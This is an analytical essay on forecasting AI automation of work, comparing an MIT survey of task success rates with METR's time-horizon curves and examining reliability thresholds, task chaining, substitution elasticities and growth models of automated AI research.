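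Evaluators with at least six months' experience in the occupation then each confirmed that an example was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and rated answers from five models without knowing that AI had written them. On the 1–9 scale, a score of 1 to 3 meant that the answer needed substantial or complete rework, and 4 to 6 that it was useful after editing. A 7 meant that the answer was just good enough for a manager to accept without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better than that.

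The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. The median example takes a person 2.75 hours. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 50% scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9. Each tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of scoring at least 7 by 0.27, which lowers a 60% success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. In about half of the 22 job families, the effect of task length was indistinguishable from zero.

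Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every task length. The best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If the trend continues, success rates will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length, or 78% to 91% if work must score a 9 to count as a success. Mertens and colleagues regard these projections as an upper bound, because growth in computing power and algorithmic progress may slow.

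Larger models, in contrast, beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks. Effective compute treats gains from scale and from better methods as interchangeable, and this result suggests that they may not be. The evidence is indirect, since the survey compares model sizes rather than training compute.

### Why METR's curve is steeper

METR found that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success on its software tasks by about 0.6. That is 2.0 per tenfold increase in length, about seven times the MIT figure. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which is consistent with the ratio of five implied by a slope of 2.0.

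When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data, they got a slope of only 1.08, perhaps because a single curve fitted to models of very different ability is flatter than each model's own curve. The slope of their own MIT curve is only a quarter of that. They tested several explanations for the difference. Dropping METR's shortest tasks lowered its slope only to 0.99. Errors in workers' time estimates would flatten the MIT curve, but the median estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Fitting a separate curve to each model in the MIT data did not produce steep curves either.

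They think the kind of task is a more likely explanation. METR's tasks, such as finding a bug, have definite solutions, while much of the work in the survey has no single right answer. But subject matter can't be the whole explanation, because the survey's slope for computer and mathematical occupations is 0.29, almost the same as the average.

The format of the tasks probably matters more. One of METR's eight-hour tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, and an automatic scorer rejects code that almost works. The tasks in the MIT survey are self-contained questions with written answers. Long tasks are often long because people have to gather information, use several tools and deal with colleagues. The survey removes most of that by design, so a model that writes a good 700-word answer to a question about a week-long project has not necessarily done a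 week's work.

Human grading could also flatten the curve, because evaluators can accept plausible answers that would fail in practice. Random errors of judgement alone are unlikely to explain the flat curve. Even if half of all verdicts were unrelated to quality and accepted 60% of answers, a true slope of 2.0 would still appear as about 0.64 between tasks of six minutes and 100 hours. But the effect could be larger if evaluators are more lenient with long tasks because these are harder to check.

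The screening step mainly raises the overall success rate, because excluding tasks that language models can't help with removes failures. The 60% therefore applies to work that was already promising for AI. Screening would flatten the curve only if the excluded tasks were mostly long. METR's selection may also favour AI, since *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best where scoring is automatic.

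Success rates should also fall steeply with length on long projects if an error in any step ruins the result, because each added step is another chance to fail. An AI with a constant hourly risk of a fatal error and a 50% chance of completing a 10-hour project would complete 93% of one-hour projects but only one in a thousand 100-hour projects. The MIT slope suggests that longer writing tasks do not contain many more steps where an error would ruin the result. AI research consists largely of long software projects, so METR's slope is the better guide for forecasting its automation. The MIT survey is better evidence for text-based work in the rest of the economy, but only for the part of a job that a written answer can cover.

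### A 40-fold longer horizon for ten points of success

A rise from 60% to 70% success adds 0.44 to the log-odds. On the MIT curve, the log-odds fall by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length, so this rise lengthens the time horizon at any fixed success rate by a factor of 10^(0.44/0.27), or about 43. On METR's slope, the same rise lengthens it by a factor of only 1.7.

The survey's fit for the best models shows how misleading a 50% horizon can be. The fitted horizon rose from about 30 hours in May 2024 to about 1,300 hours, or nearly eight months of full-time work, in August 2025, while success on 90-minute tasks rose by about 11 percentage points. The 1,300 hours is also an extrapolation far beyond the data, since 99% of the survey's examples take less than five days. For April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, the fit gives a horizon of about 500 hours. METR, using its own tasks, measured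 a horizon of 110 minutes for o3.

METR has a rule against calculating horizons from data like these. Its comparison of domains excluded any benchmark on which most models had a slope below 0.25 per doubling, and the MIT slope is 0.08 per doubling. The rule excluded a set of questions about videos, on which Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82% for videos under two minutes and still 67% for those of 30 to 60 minutes. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates. They calculate that horizons in their data double every 2.7 months, but warn that when the curve is almost flat, a tiny improvement would produce a very short doubling time.

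The 2.7-month doubling time is close to METR's recent rates, but success on any given task rises much more slowly in the MIT data. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling and a doubling every four months, the log-odds of success on a task rise by 1.8 a year, and success goes from 10% to 90% in about 2.4 years. In the MIT data the log-odds rise by 0.41 a year, and the same change takes almost 11 years. A forecaster who knows only how fast the horizon grows can't tell these two cases apart.

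Even in METR's own data, difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper's estimates of each system's ability, which are not converted into human time, still follow METR's published horizons almost exactly. So the published trend may track ability well but be a poor guide to how long a task a system can complete within the 2-to-30-minute range. There could be similar flat stretches among longer tasks, but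 researchers would have to build and test those tasks to find out.

Failures on easy tasks can also distort the time horizon. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Despite this improvement, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

### What "60% success" can mean

A success rate of 60% could mean that AI always succeeds at 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest, or that it has a 60% chance of succeeding at each task. In the first case, if users know which tasks AI can do, 60% of the work is automated and Amdahl's law gives a speedup of up to 2.5 times. In the second case, people have to check everything AI does.

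METR's data are closer to a clean split, in which an AI system either always succeeds or always fails at a given task. Each system attempted most tasks several times, and all of its attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that the figure would be about 60% if the attempts were independent. The MIT survey can't be used to check whether this holds for other work, because each model answered each example only once.

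A smooth average can hide sudden changes. Suppose AI goes from complete failure to complete success on a different 8% of an occupation's tasks each year. The average success rate rises steadily, but a worker who specialises in one of those tasks sees an abrupt jump.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

The success rate a task needs depends on how long it takes to check the result and how much an unnoticed error costs. Take the cost of a person doing the task as 1, and suppose that the AI's own time costs nothing. If a person checks every answer, at a cost of V, and redoes the failures, the average cost is V + (1 − p), where p is the success rate. If nobody checks, the average cost is (1 − p) × D, where D is the cost of an unnoticed error. Skipping the check is cheaper when

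p > 1 − V/(D − 1)

Suppose checking the AI's work takes 30% as long as doing the task, and workers redo whatever the AI gets wrong. With 60% success, each task takes 0.7 times as long as it would without AI, so workers get through 1.43 times as much. With 70% success, they get through 1.67 times as much. The 43-fold longer horizon therefore raises output by 17% at a firm that checks everything. Even perfect AI would give only a 3.3-fold gain while the checks remained, so this is uplift rather than automation.

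The next table gives the success rate above which a firm would stop checking, and the year when the best models would reach it if the MIT trend continued.

| Cost of an unnoticed error | Success rate needed | Six-minute tasks | Five-day tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the cost of the task | 70% | 2024 | 2026 |
| 10 times | 96.7% | 2030 | 2033 |
| 100 times | 99.7% | 2036 | 2038 |

On the flat curve, the shortest and longest tasks reach any given standard within about 2.3 years of each other, whereas raising the standard from 70% to 99.7% delays automation by 12 years. On METR's slope, where task length doubles every four months, the gap between the shortest and longest tasks is 3.4 years and the higher standard adds only 2.7. If the flat curve is right, the timing of a task's automation therefore depends more on how serious its errors are than on how long it is.

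The last row is speculative because a logistic curve fitted to success rates of 44% to 67% is weak evidence about 99.7%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that METR could not confidently measure horizons even at 95%. People don't reach 99.7% either. METR mentions research suggesting that they fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Firms tolerate this because they already have ways to catch human errors, and they may come to treat AI errors the same way.

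### Why automation can be lumpy when AI improves smoothly

Having to check AI's work also gives firms a reason to hand over several tasks at once. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of essential steps. A person has to check any single step that AI does in isolation, but if AI does several steps in a row (a "chain"), a person checks only the final result, so the earlier steps need no human work.

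Suppose a data analyst fetches data, analyses it and drafts a report. Each step takes an hour by hand, and checking an AI result takes 30 minutes. If the result is wrong, the AI tries again and the analyst checks again. The AI succeeds 95% of the time at fetching and drafting, but less often at the analysis.

If the analyst does the analysis by hand and leaves the other two steps to the AI, the work takes 123 minutes on average, including a check after each AI step. If the AI does all three steps as a chain, the time depends on how good the AI is at the analysis.

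| AI's success rate at the analysis | Chain of all three steps | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 332 minutes | Analysis by hand, 123 minutes |
| 20% | 166 minutes | Analysis by hand, 123 minutes |
| 27% | 123 minutes | Equal |
| 45% | 74 minutes | Chain, 74 minutes |
| 90% | 37 minutes | Chain, 37 minutes |

Until the AI's success rate on the analysis reaches 27%, improving it has no effect on output. Past that point, the firm hands over the whole sequence and every further improvement saves time. At 45%, the AI does the analysis even though a person would be the better choice for that step alone. Checking the AI's attempts, at 30 minutes each, would take 67 minutes on average, while a person could do the analysis in an hour. The example favors chains by assuming that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. The METR data suggest that an AI that fails once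 will usually fail again.

Demirer and colleagues combined records of how people use Anthropic's Claude with data on the order of steps in business processes to look for chains of steps done by AI. They found that these steps appear next to each other far more often than they would by chance. Similar steps are also more likely to be done by AI in workflows where AI does the neighbouring steps, and AI does less of the work when the steps that suit it are scattered. The evidence is correlational, and for most occupations a language model put the tasks in order, although the researchers checked its ordering against documented processes. But the evidence fits the theory and implies that counting the tasks AI can do may not be enough to predict how many of them firms will hand over to it.

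Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a similar result with a model in which tasks have no set order. Following a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, they multiply the qualities of all the tasks in a job, so one badly done task spoils the product. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook, who can't skip steps in a recipe. When a machine takes over a task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which changes whether automating the next one is profitable. As a result, firms may have to automate several tasks together or none, even if the machines improve smoothly.

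These thresholds differ between firms, so the economy as a whole may still change gradually. Inside an AI company, a few workflows make up much of the research, so differences in thresholds average out less and the automated fraction could jump. A smooth automation schedule such as Kwa's or the AI Futures Project's would not include such a jump.

### Learning that carries over between tasks

Automation also spreads from task to task when AI trained on one task gets better at others. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), doing a task produces data that make machines more productive at that task and at similar ones. If a machine takes over one task, the extra data may make a neighbouring task worth automating, and automating that task produces data for the next.

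The strength of these spillovers determines whether tasks become automatable together or separately. With strong spillovers between all tasks, capabilities rise together and a single number describes them well. With no spillovers, progress on each task depends on data from that task. For intermediate cases, Farboodi and colleagues find that a core of closely related sectors can automate quickly while the rest of the economy hardly changes, because little useful data reaches it. Software could be such a core, since programmers' use of AI produces a lot of data about programming and little about nursing. The MIT survey shows no sign of this pattern so far, since newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families. However, it covers only text-based tasks, for which developers train models on much the same data.

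Even weak spillovers eventually lead to full automation in the model, provided that a chain of similar tasks connects every task to every other. But automating the last tasks takes a very long time. If the stock of capital is fixed, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of time rather than by a constant proportion each year. For example, a share that was inversely proportional to time and stood at 50% after two years would be 25% after four years, 10% after ten and 1% only after a hundred. If the share instead halved every two years, in line with Kwa's assumption that each step removes a constant proportion, it would reach 1% after about 13 years.

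In the model, people keep these last tasks even though machines could do them, because machines are still inefficient at them and computing power is worth more elsewhere. The paper doesn't estimate how strong spillovers are in practice, so it doesn't show how long the slow phase would last. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy invest in more machines, growth becomes explosive in finite time despite the slow decline in human tasks.

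## How much do the remaining human tasks limit output?

In Farboodi and colleagues' model, people keep a shrinking set of tasks for a very long time. How much those tasks limit output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and on what people do after machines take over their old work.

### The value of free tasks

Suppose L workers are spread evenly over many equally important tasks. The models in this field mostly combine the tasks as

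output = (average over tasks of labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. If machines do a fraction f of the tasks in unlimited quantity, labour on those tasks is infinite, and infinity to a negative power is zero, so they drop out of the average. If people move to the other tasks, each of those gets L/(1−f) workers instead of L, and the formula becomes

output = L × (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ))

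If people can't move, each remaining task keeps the workers it had, and

output = L × (1−f)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Output without machines is L, so the multiplier is the power of (1−f). The first multiplier is 1/(1−f) times the second, so moving people raises output by exactly the factor Amdahl's law gives. Any further gain comes from substitution between tasks.

| σ | People move: f = 50% | 90% | 99% | People stay: f = 50% | 90% | 99% |
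|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2.8 | 32 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.61 | 5.8 | 350 | 120,000 | 2.9 | 35 | 1,200 |

The remaining human tasks limit output more when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is lower. The AI Futures Project uses σ = 1/3 for coding, *GATE* uses 0.61 by default, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. With σ = 0.3 and equally weighted tasks, output rises by a factor of 2.7 if AI does half of the tasks in unlimited quantity and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. The factor is 27 if AI does 90% of the tasks and 720 if it does 99%.

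Each halving of the share of work left to people multiplies output by the same factor, 2.8 at σ = 1/3. Going from 99% to 99.5% automation therefore multiplies output by as much as going from 0% to 50%. Nobody can measure the automated fraction to within half a percentage point, so a forecast of output beyond about 90% automation depends mostly on a guess about the last few tasks.

These multipliers are ceilings that output approaches only as AI labour grows without limit. At σ = 1/3 and 99% automation, output is multiplied by 100 with 99 AI workers per person, by about 710 with a thousand, and by 995 with ten thousand. Tadepalli's model of AI research distinguishes efficiency, the research output that a unit of compute yields on automated tasks, from capability, the share of tasks AI can perform. Better efficiency supplies more AI workers and so moves output towards the ceiling, while raising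 the ceiling requires better capability.

He objects to models without this distinction because they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. In the formula, adding students is like adding AI workers to tasks that already have plenty.

### Why two task-based models disagree

GATE and the growth model of Jones and Tonetti both divide work into essential tasks that machines take over in order. Yet growth in GATE exceeds 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, while growth in Jones and Tonetti's continuation scenario reaches 2.5% a year in 2075.

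Estimates differ partly because they assume different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, in unlimited quantity, GDP would rise by only 18% with σ at 0.3. In a similar example in the *GATE* technical paper, a third of tasks receive unlimited labour and output rises by 125% with σ at 0.67. Workers don't move to other tasks in either calculation, so σ accounts for the difference.

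GATE's default for σ may be too high. Epoch AI derived it from a survey that puts long-run elasticities for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits, because the estimates partly reflect automation itself.

Correcting σ would still not make the two models agree. The table below shows how much automation adds to yearly growth when digital workers are plentiful and capital is fixed. It uses GATE's formula for output, in which labour has an exponent of 0.65. The first column is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year.

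| Automation rate | σ = 0.3, people move | σ = 0.3, people stay | σ = 0.61, people move | σ = 0.61, people stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (US private business since 1950) | 1.6% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 4% (computer industry) | 3.7% | 1.1% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| 14% (ten points a year, starting from 30%) | 13% | 4.0% | 24% | 14% |

In the first row, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.61 increases growth from 1.6% to 2.8%, while raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 14% increases it to 13%. This also explains why Potlogea and Ho found that much stricter bottlenecks usually failed to prevent rapid growth in GATE. The bottlenecks reduced the gain from each step of automation, but the steps still came quickly.

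Tasks are no easier to automate in GATE than in Jones and Tonetti's model. In that model, tasks' suitability for machines falls steeply towards the last ones, with an exponent of 3.46, so halving the human share of tasks requires machines' overall advantage to grow 11-fold (2^3.46). Machines improve 3.6% a year faster than people, and wages rise about 2% a year relative to rents, so the 11-fold gain takes a little over 40 years at the combined rate of 5.6% a year. It takes about 17 years in the computer-industry scenario.

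On GATE's default schedule, halving the human share from 70% to 35% requires about 200 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows 4.6-fold a year, the pace used for the last row of the table, this takes three and a half years. The models differ mainly in how fast the input to automation grows. GATE's result depends on its planner's investment in AI, which far exceeds real-world spending.

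How fast the input grows also determines what happens to a task once it is automated. Under Jones and Tonetti's historical figures, machines double their productivity relative to people in about 19 years. If wages and rents don't change, an automated task still costs a third of what a worker would have charged 30 years after the switch. It doesn't become close to free within a working lifetime, so the multipliers above overstate its value. Effective compute that grows 4.6-fold a year doubles in about five and a half months, so a newly automated task in GATE soon has far more digital workers than it ever had human ones.

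The models also count tasks differently, so comparing their percentages directly is misleading. GATE starts in 2025 with 10% of tasks automated. Jones and Tonetti start from the tasks of 1950, and machines were doing 81% of those by 2023. If AI took over 30% of the work people do today, Jones and Tonetti's figure would rise only from 81% to 87%, an increase that would take 21 years at their historical rate of automation.

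Workers move freely between tasks in GATE's default settings and in Jones and Tonetti's growth model, so reallocation does not explain the gap between them. It does change the results of the economists' simpler examples. Their 18% gain from automating cognitive work assumes that displaced workers produce nothing. If those workers moved to the other human tasks and doubled the labour there, with capital staying where it was, the gain would be 48%. Jones tells audiences that making 17 of 20 links in a chain infinitely strong can have modest effects. In that example, at σ = 0.3, output rises 2.2-fold if no workers move and 15-fold if they all do. In practice, some workers will move, but more slowly than GATE or the growth model allows.

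Choosing a task-based model over a single-number one therefore does not commit a forecaster to slow change. The same task structure gives growth of under 1% or over 20%, depending on σ, the automation rate and where workers move.

### Faster coding and finished work

Software development is the first place to look for limits from the remaining human tasks, because AI has already greatly sped up coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%.

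Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged, and developers spend the time they save on their other work. By Amdahl's law, releases then rise by 30% if coding is 36% of the work behind each one. That share is plausible, so ordinary bottlenecks such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing could explain the gap. But the 180% increase in activity is the top of a range, and more activity need not mean more useful code. If only half of the extra activity were useful, the same calculation would put coding at 49% of the work.

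Anthropic's figures show a similar gap. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Under Amdahl's law, automating 80% of the work would allow a fivefold speedup. Automating 26% would allow a 1.35-fold speedup, or only 1.6-fold with σ = 1/3.

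Neither figure is enough to explain METR's estimate that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold, because progress rises less than proportionally with labour. Either AI's help with work that people still lead accounts for most of the difference, or METR's estimate is too high. A model that assigns each task to either a person or a machine cannot represent this help well, and using the 26% as f would leave it out.

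Some work that looks finished also fails at the next step. The same policy paper cites a March 2026 study by Whitfill and colleagues, whose title reports that many code changes that pass SWE-bench, a standard test of software repair, would not be merged into the real project. A forecaster who takes f from benchmarks will count such code as automated because it passes the tests. The policy paper also notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

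Outside software, Jones uses radiology as his example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the fact that reading scans is only part of the job. If machines took over 75% of a radiologist's tasks, the formula would make each radiologist four times as productive at σ = 0 and about seven times as productive at σ = 0.3. Whether that raises pay depends on how much more radiology patients want. Jones expects Uber drivers to fare worse, since a self-driving car would do their whole job. The radiology example illustrates the theory but is a weak test of it, because it doesn't show how much scan reading hospitals have handed over to machines.

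### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

AI research produces better AI, which can then do more of the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists hard-to-automate tasks among four frictions that could stop this loop from accelerating, but concludes that they won't necessarily do so if automation advances quickly enough.

The policy paper relies on a growth model from *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026), which covers research on both software and hardware. It argues that automating both fast enough could in principle produce an explosion despite the tasks that AI can't yet do. The policy paper calls this evidence indirect and says that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard or how tightly they will constrain progress. The evidence is even weaker for its main scenario, in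 which software advances alone drive the explosion. Hardware improvements depend on factories that take years to build, as the policy paper points out. Davidson and Korinek co-wrote both papers, so the growth model is not an independent check on the policy paper.

The multiplier makes it possible to work out how fast is fast enough. When people do half as much of the research as before, research labour rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1−σ)), which is 2 at σ = 0 and 2.8 at σ = 1/3. To turn labour into progress, the policy paper uses a quantity r, the returns to research effort. If research effort doubles, software efficiency eventually doubles r times. Ho and Whitfill (2025), whom the paper cites, put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Each halving of the human share therefore eventually multiplies software efficiency by

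2^(r/(1−σ))

That is between 2.3 and 3.7 at σ = 0, and between 3.5 and 7.2 at σ = 1/3.

The loop sustains itself if this gain is large enough to halve the human share again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration in this sense, as AI speeding up its own progress without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. The effective compute needed for the next halving depends on the automation schedule. In Kwa's schedule, once AI does nearly all the work, the next halving takes between 2.8 and 18 times as much effective compute. Tadepalli assumes that each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the remaining work. This implies a factor of only 1.9 if the horizon doubles every four months while effective compute grows 13-fold a year.

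| Automation schedule | Growth needed to halve the human share | σ = 0: gain of 2.3 to 3.7 | σ = 1/3: gain of 3.5 to 7.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 1.9× | sustains itself | sustains itself |
| Kwa, fastest | 2.8× | depends on r | sustains itself |
| Kwa, midpoint | 7.2× | dies out | borderline at the highest r |
| Kwa, slowest | 18× | dies out | dies out |

Both sides can therefore be right under their own assumptions. Bottlenecks don't prevent acceleration when each one is removed soon after the last, and at σ = 1/3 the loop continues under a schedule that would stop it at σ = 0. The difference between Tadepalli's schedule and Kwa's midpoint matters more than the range of estimates for r.

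The table treats labour as the only input to research, so it overstates the strength of the loop where experiments also limit progress, because r for labour alone is then lower. This is why automation adds little to the pace of progress in Kwa's own model. The table also describes the late stage, and the loop is weaker early on. On Kwa's schedule, when AI does half of the work, a given rise in effective compute removes only half as large a proportion of the remaining human tasks as it does in the late stage. This fits the policy paper's judgement that today's gains in research productivity have not reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

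The result would change again if AI's capabilities were uneven across tasks. In the first section's example, going from 90% to 95% automation takes 100 times as much effective compute, far more than any gain in the table. A loop that had been accelerating would stall there until growth in chips and spending provided enough compute to automate the hard tasks.

### Whether judgement stays scarce

The opposing view is that some human work grows with AI output. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats a project as a long series of decisions. A fixed proportion of these are novel, meaning that the AI cannot infer what the person wants. People have to specify the novel decisions, check the results, correct mistakes and divide the project into pieces that AI can handle. The effort each of these takes rises with the number of decisions, so a project twice as large takes twice as much human effort.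 A better AI reduces the effort per decision, but total effort still grows in proportion to the size of the project.

In Liang's simulations of the model, people spent 0.84 units of effort per decision when 30% of decisions were novel, where one unit is the effort needed to specify a novel decision. A much more accurate AI that also caught most of its own errors reduced this to 0.36. When 80% of decisions were novel, people spent 1.99 units per decision. If making a decision by hand takes about as much effort as specifying it, delegating such a project would take about twice as much human effort as doing it without AI.

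Liang acknowledges that the model is not a proof and that the proportionality between human effort and project size follows almost directly from its assumptions. This proportionality also matters less to a forecast than it appears to, because output per person depends on the effort per decision, which plays the same role as 1−f in Amdahl's law. If that effort fell from 0.36 to 0.0036, people would finish 100 times as much work, and human effort would still be exactly proportional to project size. A forecast therefore needs to estimate how quickly the effort per decision falls and whether it has a floor.

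One of Liang's own arguments suggests that the need for human checks could fall quickly. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. To keep at least an 80% chance of no mistakes between checks, a person has to check the work every 22 steps. Liang, following the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, says that each further "nine" of reliability takes about the same engineering effort, and presents this as a reason for slow progress. But going from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the interval between checks from 22 steps to 223. If nines arrive at a steady pace, the number of checks needed for a given amount of work falls tenfold at regular intervals, which is the kind of decline that Kwa's schedule assumes.

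Human effort also falls when software can check the results. In another of Liang's calculations, where 30% of decisions are novel, it drops from 0.37 to 0.08 units per decision if software can verify the results completely. The policy paper predicts that companies will automate AI research before most other work, partly because its results are easier to measure. Liang also lists AI that learns during a task as a condition under which the model would fail, because later decisions would be less novel to the AI than earlier ones. Human effort would then grow only with the logarithm of the project's size.

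That leaves judging what is worth doing, and the evidence on this is mixed. The policy paper cites studies in which AI was sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. In another, AI systems working on their own found better solutions than people to a problem in AI safety research. These studies compared AI with people on questions that somebody had already framed and that experiments could settle. AI did badly at designing evaluations for METR, where experiments could not settle what the right answer was. Forecasters should therefore expect the effort of checking work to fall sooner than the effort of choosing what to work on.

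Some research steps also take time that no amount of labour can shorten. A large training run can last three months or more. If a new generation of AI takes six months and its training run takes three of them, perfectly automating everything else would only halve the interval between generations. Developers can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training run, but according to the policy paper, it is unclear how far that can go.

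If people always have to do 5% of AI research, research labour rises at most 20-fold at σ = 0 and 89-fold at σ = 1/3. With Ho and Whitfill's range for r, software efficiency would eventually be between 36 and about 5,000 times as high as it would have been without automation. At the fivefold yearly growth that Kwa assumes, that gain equals between two and five years of progress. Once AI had taken over the other 95%, further gains would again depend on how fast the human researchers' own work improved and how many of them companies hired.
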